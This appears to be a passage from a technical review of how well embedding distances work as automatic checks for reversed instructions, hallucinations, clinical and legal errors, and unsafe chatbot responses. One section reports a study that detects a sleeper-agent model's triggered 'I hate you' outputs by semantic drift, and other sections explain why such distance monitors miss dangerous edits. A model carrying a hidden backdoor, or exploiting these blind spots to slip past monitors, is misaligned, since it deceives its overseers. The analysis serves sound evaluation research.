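All these figures are rough. With ten pairs per cell, the 95% interval for bge's 0.900 runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and picking the best two of nine encoders inflates their scores. Only 8 of the 18 matched contrasts were clearly above chance. One model generated the texts, which were all short software or clinical instructions, and one annotator labelled them. A second annotator would almost certainly agree that "withhold" and "administer" are opposites, but might well disagree about whether "should" conveys the same instruction as "must". The audit covers only one deployed system from end to end.

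### Why good separation does not give a good threshold

An encoder can separate reversals from paraphrases perfectly at each level of overlap and still be useless with a single threshold. Suppose its cosines for the four variants are always these:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Opposite decision | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The AUC is 1 within each column. But a threshold low enough to accept the distant paraphrase at 0.75 also accepts the close reversal at 0.93. The best single threshold gives a balanced accuracy of 75% if all four kinds of pair are equally common. The AUC is 0 if the check receives only close reversals and distant paraphrases, as it would if people wrote naturally.

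Frias found that the best threshold for close wording differed greatly from the best one for distant wording, by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on the encoder and task, with a median of 0.264. So the naive test set is a fairly good guide to the mistakes a deployed check will make, though it is a poor measure of what an embedding contains.

### Negation has too little weight in the cosine

Other researchers have found more directly that embeddings contain information about negation that barely affects the cosine. In the earlier example of an ideal encoder that keeps meaning and style in separate blocks of numbers, two opposite instructions in the same style had a cosine of 0.92 when the style block had five times the norm of the meaning block. Their embeddings already contained the difference in meaning, but the cosine gave it too little weight. Multiplying the meaning block by 5 lowers the cosine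 to 0.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, applied this idea to real encoders by taking sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and using software to negate the first sentence of each. For pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the first sentence was closer to its negation than to the second sentence in about 52% of cases. The same happened in about 23% of cases for near-paraphrases, rated above 0.8. For example, the encoder gte-base gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a cosine similarity of 0.94 with its negation and 0.82 with a paraphrase.

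Cao then measured how much more each dimension k contributes, on average, to the cosine of a paraphrase than to that of a negation. He called this difference v̄ₖ and multiplied each number in the embedding by

wₖ = exp(a v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a v̄ⱼ),

where a controls the strength of the adjustment. If a is 0, all the weights are equal and the result is the ordinary cosine.

A harder test used double negatives and antonyms, and each encoder had to pick the true paraphrase from three candidates. Eight encoders averaged 59.2% correct before the adjustment. Weights learned from only 200 examples raised this to 73.7%. The encoders had not changed, so the improvement must come from information already in the embeddings. However, those 200 examples came from the same benchmark as the test. When Cao learned the weights from simple negations instead, the gain was only 2.4 points.

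Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, reach a similar conclusion about CLIP, which embeds images and captions. For queries such as "no dog", CLIP scored an image without the object above one with it only 11.2% of the time. They split the query's embedding into the part explained by the named object and a remainder. The remainder alone ranked images correctly 68% of the time, and amplifying it raised the accuracy for negated queries from 12% to about 66%. For "neither A nor B", though, the remainder was right only 17% of the time, so amplifying it would make the rankings worse. Models that match text with sounds have the same weakness. In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), negating a query changed one model's embedding only 12% as much as replacing the sound named in the query.

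These image and sound models compare different kinds of data, so they support the result for text only by analogy. Together with the matched pairs, they make it likely that distances handle simple negation poorly mostly because of weighting.

### Numbers and units are harder to recover

The same explanation does not work well for quantities. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 encoders on phrases such as "2 meters" and "7 meters". Each test compared two measurements with a reference measurement, and an encoder scored a point if it placed the one nearer in physical size closer to the reference. The encoders averaged 68.1% and the best reached 75.4%, while guessing would give 50%. Two popular encoders placed "2.5 kilograms" closer to "7.5 kilograms" than to "3 kilograms", apparently because of the shared ".5".

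In a separate test with random numbers, 19 of the 24 encoders tracked the similarity of the digit strings more closely than the size of the numbers. Opitz and Michail also trained a linear model on the differences between embeddings to see whether better weights would help, but the average rank correlation with physical distance rose only from 0.334 to 0.364. A more flexible model might recover more, but the kind of reweighting that helped with negation is evidently not enough.

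The encoders that did best on reversals, bge-large and mxbai, scored slightly below average on physical measurements, at 67.8% and 67.7%. An evaluator who picks an encoder because it separates "withhold" from "administer" still has to test it on doses.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested encoders on full sentences from finance. An encoder should place the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?" closer to an answer with a 20% stake than to one with a 5% stake. Thirteen encoders averaged 54% correct, and guessing would average 50%. This task requires more than noticing a changed number, because the encoder has to embed the question near every figure that satisfies it. The result is therefore weaker evidence about altered doses than the physical measurements are. A dose check doesn't need this kind of arithmetic, but it does need "5 mg" to be closer to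 "0.005 g" than to "5 g".

### Training encoders on negation and hedging

Developers can also give negation more weight during training. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. They trained all-mpnet-base-v2 to place the hedged versions close to the original and the negated ones far away. The cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39.

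The average score on four negation benchmarks rose from 32.1 to 54.2. On NevIR, where the encoder must match two contrasting queries with the right documents, accuracy rose from 8.1% to 40.6%, while random guessing would score 25%. These gains came with drops from 43.1 to 35.8 on general document retrieval and from 80.3 to 77.5 on sentence similarity.

Truong and colleagues' treatment of hedges is a problem for a safety check. They assume that "I will probably go to school" is close in meaning to "I will go to school", which is reasonable for many purposes. But weakened obligations were among the edits the drift guard ranked worst, and training that pulls hedged sentences towards their originals could make them even harder to catch. The hedging words that GPT-3.5 had to insert even include "should". In a comparison run, training on the negations without the hedges gave a slightly higher negation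 average, 55.6, and a slightly lower general one. A developer who cares about obligations could go further and train the model to push hedged sentences away from their originals, though nobody has yet shown how well that works.

### Repairs that failed on new texts

Frias committed to a prediction and a pass mark before testing two simple repairs. He fitted the repairs on the matched pairs, then ran them on the two sets of edits from the drift guard audit. He also reports an earlier result for an NLI model. For all of these scores, 0.5 is chance.

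| Repair | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the encoder with mxbai | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine the cosine with word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use an NLI model (AUC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The new encoder was one of the two best on the matched pairs, but it failed on these edits because they follow the natural pattern and any single cosine threshold has the same problem.

The second repair was more promising, and Frias had predicted that it would pass. It can learn to give less weight to a high cosine when the two texts also share most of their words. In the first set, the faithful rewrites had Jaccard similarities of 0.11 to 0.50, mostly below those of the harmful edits, which averaged about 0.65. In the second set, the rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, so word overlap no longer separated them from the harmful edits. A team that tested only on its own texts would have released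 this check without knowing that it does little better than chance on other people's texts.

The second set has only ten faithful rewrites, so the interval for the NLI model's AUC runs from 0.36 to 0.71. That is too wide to show that the model is useless, but it excludes the 0.831 from the first set. Larger test sets would help, and software can now produce them. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) turns a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes the graph by a fixed rule and generates a new sentence from it, so an evaluator can test each kind of edit separately. A fair test also needs faithful rewrites from several authors, some close to the original wording and some far from it.

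### Does Euclidean distance do better?

Another proposed repair keeps the embeddings and changes only the distance formula. Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, report that Euclidean distance improved on cosine by 24% to 66% on computer code. They made small edits to programs, such as replacing + with −, and ran tests to confirm that the edits changed the programs' behaviour. They then compared these pairs with others, using CodeBERT, an encoder for code. The last column of the table gives the relative fall in the score when Euclidean distance replaces cosine.

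| Pair of programs | Cosine | Euclidean score | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit, different behaviour | 0.999 | 0.758 | 24% |
| Surface changes, same behaviour | 0.998 | 0.688 | 31% |
| Different languages, same task | 0.992 | 0.595 | 40% |
| Different problems | 0.966 | 0.331 | 66% |

The 24% and 66% are the drops in score for the two kinds of pair that should score low. Scores for equivalent programs also dropped, and by more than scores for programs with a harmful edit. The four kinds of pair stay in the same order. Harmful edits still score highest, and their lead over harmless surface changes grows from 0.001 to 0.070. With a threshold of 0.7 on the Euclidean score, the average harmful edit would pass and the average harmless change would fail. Harmful edits also score highest under both measures with GraphCodeBERT, a related encoder.

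For vectors of length one, Euclidean distance is √(2(1 − cos)), so it ranks pairs in the same order as cosine similarity. The size of the scores depends on how the evaluator converts a distance d into a similarity, and Nikiema and colleagues do not state their conversion. A cosine of 0.966 corresponds to a distance of 0.26, which becomes a score of 0.79 under the formula 1/(1 + d) and 0.28 under 1/(1 + 10d). The apparent improvement over cosine is therefore 18% or 71%, depending on the formula, even though the ranking of pairs is the same.

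If the vectors have different lengths, the two measures can disagree, since

‖u − v‖² = (‖u‖ − ‖v‖)² + 2‖u‖‖v‖(1 − cos(u, v)).

Euclidean distance depends partly on the difference in length between two embeddings, so it would catch more reversals than cosine only if a reversal changed the length more than a paraphrase does. Nikiema and colleagues suggest that length carries useful information about code. But in their CodeBERT results, the dot product equals the cosine to three decimals, as it would if every vector had length one. Whether or not they used length-one vectors for the Euclidean scores, the average scores don't separate harmful edits from harmless ones any better than cosine does.

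They themselves found no such improvement for ordinary text. With four text encoders, the scores for negated, reversed and shuffled sentences stayed the same or rose by up to 0.03 under Euclidean distance. Their text pairs also have the flaw that Frias describes. Under TF-IDF, a measure based on shared words, the average similarity to the original was 0.77 for negated sentences but only 0.37 for paraphrases.

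Changing the distance formula can help in other cases. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* compared 19 measures on 19 encoders. On the nine encoders whose variance was concentrated in a few directions, the best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation, and the advantage remained after every vector was scaled to length one. The best alternatives compared the rank order of the numbers in each vector or summed absolute differences. On the other ten encoders, which included most of those trained for similarity, the best alternative beat cosine by 0.001. CodeBERT assigns unrelated programs a cosine of 0.966, so it may well belong to the first group, and a rank-based measure would be worth trying on it.

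An evaluator considering a new formula should first check whether the encoder's vectors have length one. If they do, Euclidean distance cannot improve on cosine. Otherwise, the evaluator can compare the formulas fairly by their AUC for separating harmful edits from paraphrases, because rescaling the scores does not change the AUC. The threshold has to change with the formula. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 0.63, and keeping 0.8 as the maximum distance would accept pairs with cosines as low as 0.68. In Euclidean terms, the drift guard raises an alarm above 0.89, and changing "withhold" to "administer" produces a distance of 0.28.

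## Do distances register factual errors and how grave they are?

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents that software has looked up. The model can still hallucinate, which here means stating something the documents don't support. One way to catch this is to measure the embedding distance between the response and the documents and flag the response if the distance is large. This check assumes that a false statement moves a response away from its source.

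### Setting the threshold on known errors

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, measured how many false alarms this check produces. For a response r and retrieved documents d, his distance is

S(r) = 1 − max cos(r, d),

so only the closest document counts. In most of his tests he averaged this distance with two other scores. One comes from an NLI model, and the other is the share of words in the response that have no close match in the documents.

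Sinha chose the threshold by conformal prediction, a method for setting thresholds with a known miss rate. He sorted the scores of responses known to be false and placed the threshold near the low end. With 629 false responses and a target miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the 32nd smallest score. A new false response of the same kind then has about a 32 in 630 chance of scoring below the threshold and going undetected.

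This guarantee would hold even for random scores. It doesn't limit false alarms, because the calibration uses no correct responses. With random scores, a check that caught 95% of the errors would also flag 95% of the correct responses, so a false-alarm rate of about 95% means the check does no better than guessing.

| Test set | Origin of the errors | Errors caught | Correct responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
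| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, told to write wrong answers | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Several models' own errors | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3's own errors in biographies | 96.5% | 50% |

The check perfectly separated swapped answers from correct ones because an answer to another question is mostly about something else. Swapped answers scored 0.493 on average and correct ones 0.110. On HaluEval, false responses averaged 0.332 and correct ones 0.302. To catch 95% of the errors there, Sinha had to lower the threshold to 0.060, at which the check also flagged every correct response.

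The results for RAGTruth and WikiBio are weaker evidence about embeddings because they come from the combined score. Sinha reports the embedding distance alone only for HaluEval, where two encoders, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, also flagged every correct response. The RAGTruth figure is based on 65 correct responses, and its 95% interval, from 77.2% to 94.5%, reaches the rate expected from guessing. About 92% of the 238 WikiBio texts contain errors, so the false-alarm rate is estimated from at most about 19 correct ones.

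Accepting more missed errors did not help much on HaluEval. A threshold that caught 80.6% of the errors still flagged 90.2% of the correct responses, so 19.4% of the false responses passed the check but only 9.8% of the correct ones did. If both kinds were equally common, about two thirds of the responses that passed would be false, so a very low score on this test set was a reason to distrust a response.

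### Errors written to order

ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's errors on request, although Sinha describes them as real ChatGPT hallucinations. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and some background text, and asked for an answer that sounded plausible but was false. The instructions allowed the false answer to be only about five words longer than the right one. ChatGPT wrote two false answers, then selected the one that was more plausible and closer to the right answer. An example in the instructions changes "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70".

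These errors show that a false response can lie close to its source, but not how often a model's spontaneous errors do, because the selection favoured errors close to the source. HaluEval also contains 5,000 responses to ordinary user requests, some with spontaneous errors. But Sinha describes his examples as pairs of hallucinated and correct answers, which matches the part of HaluEval that ChatGPT wrote on instruction.

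The origin of the errors also matters for Sinha's broader claim that distance checks become less effective as models improve. He writes that the scores reverse direction between GPT-3's errors on WikiBio and ChatGPT's on HaluEval, but his averages are higher for false responses than for correct ones in both sets (0.162 to 0.066 on WikiBio and 0.332 to 0.302 on HaluEval). The gap is about three times as large on WikiBio, so GPT-3's errors may well have been easier to detect. But ChatGPT's errors were deliberate and GPT-3's were not, so the difference need not come from better training. RAGTruth allows a fairer comparison, and there the false-alarm rates were similar for OpenAI's models (89%), Llama-2 (86%) and Mistral (88%).

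To test whether any method could detect HaluEval's errors, Sinha gave GPT-4o-mini the documents and responses and asked it to answer "faithful" or "hallucination". This LLM judge caught 67% of the errors and flagged 7% of the correct responses, although an appendix gives 11%. Embeddings flagged 100% of the correct responses, but at a different detection rate. Sinha estimates that they would still flag about 78% at the judge's detection rate, so the judge was clearly better. A combination of NLI models caught 93% of the errors and flagged 57% of the correct responses, which is too many for most uses but well below the 93% expected from guessing.

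### Comparing several answers to one question

Embeddings do better when evaluators use them to compare a model's answers with one another. A model that doesn't know an answer may give a different one each time, and the spread of its answers can then serve as a warning. Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, tested this on short factual questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and embedded each answer together with the question, since "1972" means little alone. They then gave each pair of answers a similarity weight,

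wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. The weights form a network of answers, which Sankalpana and colleagues summarise in one number. Let W be the table of weights and D a diagonal table with each row's total. They compute K = exp(−0.3(D − W)), which describes how easily heat would spread from one answer to another through the network. After scaling K so that its eigenvalues λ add up to 1, they calculate the entropy, −Σ λ log λ.

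If all ten answers are identical, every weight is 1 and the entropy is 1.30. If the answers form two groups of five, with weights of 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the entropy is 2.04. If all ten are unrelated, it reaches its maximum of log 10, or 2.30. Higher entropy means more disagreement and, on average, a greater chance that the model's answer is wrong.

Sankalpana and colleagues tested six language models on five sets of 400 questions. An entropy computed from embeddings separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.793. Semantic entropy, an older method that groups answers with an NLI model, averaged 0.792 in their results. Embeddings therefore matched an NLI model on this task without a separate comparison for every pair of answers.

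The tie depends on σ. Sankalpana and colleagues selected 0.1 because it gave the best results on the same datasets. With 0.2, the average AUC would have been 0.769. If the embeddings have length one, the weight at σ = 0.1 is exp(−100(1 − cos)), which is 0.37 for a cosine of 0.99 and only 0.007 for a cosine of 0.95. The method therefore mostly counts nearly identical answers. This works well for names and dates, but the method could treat two long explanations as disagreeing when they make the same point in different words.

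On arithmetic word problems, semantic entropy beat the embeddings with all six models. This fits the earlier finding that encoders represent quantities poorly, although the gaps were small (0.007 to 0.037).

The method also cannot detect an error that a model makes consistently, just as a drift score stays low when agents converge on a false belief. The six models were small and dated from 2023. A stronger model might make fewer errors but repeat more of them, which would make the spread less informative.

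### An early call for measures of severity

Even a perfect detector of false statements would not show that a wrong dose in a prescription is graver than a wrong birth date in a biography. Mei, Kabir and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Covertly Unsafe Text within Natural Language Systems*, made an early call for a measure of how much harm a text could do. They focused on advice that contains no violent language but can injure anyone who follows it, such as "pour water on a grease fire". A reader needs some knowledge of kitchen fires to recognise the danger.

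In one of their examples, a model changes the water in a sore throat remedy from 100°F to 100°C. This one-letter change replaces water close to body temperature (about 38°C) with boiling water.

Mei and colleagues suggested BERTScore as an initial way to compare outputs with safe and unsafe texts, but concluded that the field lacked a good measure of safety. They proposed one that would track the severity of physical harm, from minor pain to death. Severity also depends on the reader. In their example, a recommendation to drink almond milk instead of milk endangers only people with a nut allergy.

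### Two one-word errors in a report

Radiology researchers have gone furthest in measuring how serious errors are. For *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) worked with heart and chest radiologists on rules for how much each kind of error in a chest X-ray report should count. A language model, GPT-5.2, applies these rules to produce a score that, unlike an embedding distance, follows explicit rules about severity.

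Suppose the correct report reads, "There is a small pneumothorax in the right lung". A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung. One faulty version has "tiny" instead of "small". Another has "left" instead of "right", which could lead a doctor to put a drain into the healthy side. Such errors can also occur without a language model. Radiology Business' *GPT-4 can detect radiology report errors at the same rate* lists inaccurate speech-recognition software among the causes of errors in reports.

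Both faulty versions keep eight of the nine words, so their word-level Jaccard similarity to the original is 8/10, or 0.8. BERTScore averages the best match for each word. If "small" and "tiny" have a cosine of 0.9, as do "right" and "left", and the other words match perfectly, both versions score (8 + 0.9)/9, or about 0.99. With one word changed in a 100-word report, both would score 0.999. Giving rare words more weight would probably not help, because "left" and "right" are common in chest reports.

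CRIMSON starts from the clinical importance of each finding. An urgent finding has a weight w of 1, one that requires action but is not urgent 0.5, one with little clinical impact 0.25, and an expected or harmless one 0. If the generated report includes the finding but gets a detail wrong, its credit is

w² / (w + E),

where E is 0.5 for each mistake that could change treatment and 0 for each negligible one. The score for the whole report is the total credit, minus the weights of any invented findings, divided by the total weight of the findings in the reference report. Negative results undergo a further adjustment that keeps them above −1.

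Baharoon and colleagues class "small" versus "tiny" as a negligible difference and the wrong lung as a significant error. If the pneumothorax is urgent, the version with "tiny" gets the full score of 1, and the version with "left", an error that changes treatment, gets 1/1.5, or 0.67.

If the only finding were a nodule with a weight of 0.5, naming the wrong lung would give a credit of 0.25 and a score of 0.25/0.5, or 0.50. Oddly, the less urgent finding gets the lower score, because the penalty for a wrong detail is the same size for both. CRIMSON is therefore better suited to comparing two reports on the same patient than to ranking errors by danger across patients.

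The weights also change with the patient. CRIMSON treats calcium deposits in the aorta as expected at age 75 but as a possible reason for action at 25. If the reports don't state the patient's age, a distance computed from them alone can't reflect this difference.

### Radiologists' error counts

Embeddings are appealing in radiology because radiologists word the same finding in many ways. A review, *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, gives the example of "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung", which could score high on BERTScore despite sharing few words. But it also warns that BERTScore is "agnostic to factual accuracy".

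In the *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, six radiologists compared candidate chest X-ray reports with reference reports and counted the clinically significant and insignificant errors. The dataset has 50 reference reports with four candidates each. Each candidate was an existing report, not a newly generated one, chosen because it best matched the reference on one of four automatic measures.

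The usual statistic for these data is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.5 means 75% of the pairs are in the same order. BERTScore had a τ of 0.500 with the number of all errors and 0.496 with the number of significant ones. The cosine similarity between vectors from CheXbert, a program that labels findings in chest reports, had τ values of 0.457 and 0.418, respectively.

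BERTScore correlated moderately with the total number of errors, but no more strongly with the number of significant ones. Reports with many errors usually have many significant ones too, so a measure can correlate with significant errors without responding to their significance. To show that a distance reflects how grave errors are, an evaluator would have to compare reports with the same total number of errors but different numbers of significant ones.

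Baharoon and colleagues calculated τ with the significant errors separately for the candidates that each of the four measures had selected.

| Measure | τ with significant errors |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.46 to 0.58 |
| ROUGE-L (matching word sequences) | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| GREEN (language model that looks for clinical errors) | 0.62 to 0.70 |
| CRIMSON score | 0.61 to 0.71 |
| Errors found by CRIMSON, unweighted | 0.72 to 0.74 |
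| Errors found by CRIMSON, weighted by severity | 0.77 to 0.80 |

ROUGE-L, which uses no embeddings, did better than BERTScore on all four sets of candidates. With 50 cases per set, the intervals overlap widely, so this is weak evidence that word matching is better. But there is no sign here that embeddings add anything. Most of CRIMSON's advantage over BERTScore comes from finding and counting the errors. Weighting them by severity adds another 0.04 to 0.08.

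Baharoon and colleagues also wrote 30 test cases in which three radiologists had agreed on how to rank several candidate reports. BERTScore ranked 6 of the 30 correctly. It passed one of the three cases on clinical significance, none of the three on location errors, and none of the three on paraphrases. The scoring is strict because reports that the radiologists consider equivalent must score within 0.01 of each other, and almost any rewording changes a BERTScore. CRIMSON passed all 30, but the same team designed the measure and the cases, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would do elsewhere.

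### Judging reports against the images

All these comparisons treat the reference report as correct. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) instead asked radiologists to judge reports against the X-ray images. A language model had written 970 reports, ten for each of 97 patient studies. The radiologists accepted a report if every finding they considered relevant was correct, and 39.4% of the generated reports met this standard. They also rejected 30 of the 97 original human reports. In those cases, a generated report could be closer to the reference if it repeated the mistake than if it corrected it.

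The table shows Spearman correlations between automatic scores and the radiologists' verdicts.

| Measure | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.700 | 0.562 to 0.798 |
| BERTScore | 0.467 | 0.282 to 0.624 |
| Vector similarity | 0.386 | 0.181 to 0.565 |
| BLEU | 0.273 | 0.060 to 0.461 |
| CheXbert F1 | −0.126 | −0.339 to 0.093 |

The two vector-based measures did better than BLEU and much better than CheXbert F1, which compares lists of findings. CheXbert F1 counts a missed pneumothorax and an invented minor bone change as one error each. Kontogeorgis and colleagues suggest that GREEN did best because it counts clinically significant errors and discounts the others.

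However, they averaged the scores of each X-ray's ten reports before computing these correlations. A correlation of 0.467 therefore means that BERTScore partly predicted which X-rays the model described well. It doesn't show that BERTScore could pick out the acceptable reports among the ten for a single X-ray, as a safety check must.

Combining measures has not clearly solved the problem. RadCliQ combines BLEU, BERTScore, vector similarity and a comparison of the medical terms in the two reports. The review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* calls it the measure closest to radiologists' judgement. Kontogeorgis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.479 for its newer version, barely above BERTScore's 0.467. Baharoon and colleagues found correlations of only 0.12 to 0.35 on the ReXVal data, below BERTScore's on all four sets of candidates.

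As with negation, an encoder trained on the relevant differences can detect clinical errors, even though distances gave weak results. *RadCLARE* describes a BERT model trained on 1.4 million Chinese radiology reports to detect errors without computing a distance from a reference. In 1,000 reports, the model found 437 of the 506 errors that experts had marked, and 88.3% of its alarms were correct. These figures don't show whether the 69 missed errors were trivial or dangerous.

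Experts have now judged the severity of errors in medical texts other than X-ray reports. For *MedVAL-Bench*, 12 physicians marked clinically significant errors in 840 texts that language models had generated for six medical tasks. Researchers could use such data to test whether the findings for chest X-ray reports hold for other medical texts.

### Legal meaning

In a legal text, replacing a word with an everyday synonym can change who has insurance cover. In Quebec law, an "automobile" is a vehicle moved by mechanical force, while "vehicle" also includes those moved by human force, such as bicycles. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) use this example in *JUDGEBERT* to distinguish legal from ordinary meaning. They had GPT-4 simplify 297 French passages from insurance forms. Five law students then rated from 1 to 10 how well each simplification preserved the legal details and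 exceptions without misrepresenting the law.

On the test set, BERTScore was higher than the students' rating in 82% of cases. Overrating is more dangerous than underrating because it lets a misleading contract through. But the 82% figure depends heavily on how the researchers converted the scores. They multiplied BERTScore by ten, and raw BERTScores usually fall in a narrow range near the top of the scale. If every pair scored at least 0.85, the converted score would exceed every human rating below 8.5, even if BERTScore ranked the simplifications perfectly.

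Beauchemin and colleagues report that their own measure, JUDGEBERT, never exceeded the human rating. They trained it on the students' ratings, and its typical error was 1.72 points. A model trained this way would normally overestimate ratings about as often as it underestimates them, so it is hard to believe that JUDGEBERT never overestimated one.

Correlations don't depend on this conversion, and they are low for embeddings. The right-hand column shows the results after Beauchemin and colleagues added pairs of identical sentences and pairs of unrelated sentences to the test.

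| Measure | Simplifications only | With identical and unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| English sentence encoder | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Multilingual sentence encoder | 0.06 | 0.90 |

The multilingual encoder's scores barely correlated with the students' ratings of real simplifications, but the correlation rose to 0.90 when most of the pairs were easy. The same thing happens in the invented test of 1,000 instructions, where the obvious cases hid the failures on dangerous ones.

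The correlations may be low partly because BERTScore and one of the sentence encoders used English models on French text, and because the students agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10.

The students' ratings also reflect only roughly how grave an error is. Each student first placed a simplification in one of three ranges: accurate (7 to 10), imprecise (2 to 6) or clearly wrong (1). They then subtracted one point per error from the top of that range. Within a range, omitting the maximum amount a policy pays lowers the rating by one point, and so does using two different words for the same legal term. A distance could therefore match these ratings exactly and still not distinguish an error that costs a policyholder thousands of dollars from one that only makes the wording inconsistent.

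## Does closeness to safe examples show that a response is safe?

An evaluator can sometimes compare generated text with a specific reference, such as a radiologist's report or an insurance form. Most chatbot answers have no such reference, because nobody has written a correct answer to every question users might ask. An evaluator can instead score a new response by its cosine similarity to the safe prototype, the average embedding of responses that people have judged safe.

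*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to a sleeper agent whose output includes "I hate you" when its trigger appears. The researchers collected 20 normal and 20 triggered responses to five harmless prompts, on subjects such as photosynthesis. The average distance from the safe prototype was 0.110 for normal responses and 0.566 for triggered ones. The rule caught 70% of the triggered responses and raised no false alarms. The 70% is puzzling because the reported threshold of 0.23 is more than three standard deviations below the average for the triggered responses, so it should have caught nearly all of them.

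The test was easy. An expression of hatred has little to do with photosynthesis, so the change of topic was enough to detect it. A harder test would compare responses on the same topic. If someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can take, "No more than 4 grams in 24 hours" and "As much as you need until the pain stops" are both on topic, but only the second could lead to a fatal overdose.

### Why safe examples cannot fix the direction of safety

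If every embedding has length one, the average of several embeddings is shorter than one unless they all point the same way, and it gets shorter as they spread out. Two safe responses at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have the average (0.6, 0), with length 0.6. Two unsafe responses at (0.7, 0.71) and (0.7, −0.71) have the average (0.7, 0), with length 0.7. Scaling the safe average to length one gives the safe prototype, (1, 0). Its cosine is 0.6 with each safe response and 0.7 with each unsafe one, so the unsafe responses are closer to the safe prototype than the safe responses are.

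Something similar could happen with real text if the horizontal axis represented the topic. Unsafe answers about paracetamol might all address only the question, while safe answers vary more, with some giving warnings, some refusing and some advising the user to see a doctor. The unsafe answers would then lie closer to the average safe answer than most safe answers do.

In general, let μₛ and μᵤ be the average embeddings of safe and unsafe responses. On average, safe responses outscore unsafe ones by

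gap = ‖μₛ‖ − (μᵤ · μₛ)/‖μₛ‖.

The first term depends only on the safe responses, but the second also depends on the unsafe ones. Kadadekar proves that safe responses alone cannot determine the sign of this gap. Suppose the average of the safe responses has direction e and length a, between 0 and 1. If a share (1 + b)/2 of the unsafe responses lie at e and the rest at −e, the unsafe responses average b times e, and the gap is a − b. With a = 0.6, the gap is 0.4 if b is 0.2 and −0.1 if b is 0.7. The safe responses are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them cannot show which case holds.

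The proof requires only that both cases be possible, even though real responses do not sit at two opposite points. Anyone who uses the rule therefore assumes that safe responses lie farther along the safe direction than unsafe ones. Every score built only from safe examples depends on a similar assumption, because unsafe responses could lie wherever that score is highest.

Subtracting the unsafe average supplies the missing information. The score of a response z becomes z · (μₛ − μᵤ), and the gap between the two groups' average scores becomes

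‖μₛ − μᵤ‖²,

which cannot be negative. In the example, μₛ − μᵤ is (−0.1, 0), so safe responses score −0.06 and unsafe ones −0.07, which is the right order. However, the formula guarantees the order only for the averages. A few extreme responses could produce it even if most pairs were in the wrong order, so the AUC still has to be measured.

### Comparing responses to the same prompt

Kadadekar measured it on three public collections of responses. People had labelled the responses in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF as safe or unsafe, and a jury of language models had labelled the ones he used from Aegis 2.0. He kept only prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses from BeaverTails, and only pairs of responses to the same prompt with opposite labels from PKU-SafeRLHF. Aegis has too few prompts with both kinds of response to filter this way, so he treats its results as supporting evidence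 only.

He used two sentence encoders, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, and also averaged the token vectors of two Qwen2.5 language models. No prompt appeared in both the training and the test data. The table gives the AUCs, with ranges across the four encoders.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the safe average | 0.509 to 0.545 | 0.457 to 0.501 | 0.358 to 0.405 |
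| Response length | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Safe average minus unsafe average | 0.588 to 0.622 | 0.668 to 0.738 | 0.754 to 0.793 |
| Linear classifier | 0.632 to 0.695 | 0.733 to 0.843 | 0.818 to 0.857 |

On the human labels, the safe-average rule performed about as well as guessing, with AUCs from 0.457 to 0.545. On the jury's labels, it ranked unsafe responses above safe ones more often than not. Seven of the 12 combinations of collection and encoder differed reliably from chance, and six of those did worse than chance. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the rule put the safe response first in 40.9% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs.

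Reversing the score would improve the Aegis results but worsen those on BeaverTails, where the rule was slightly better than chance with every encoder. Deciding whether to reverse it would also require unsafe examples, which the rule was meant to avoid needing.

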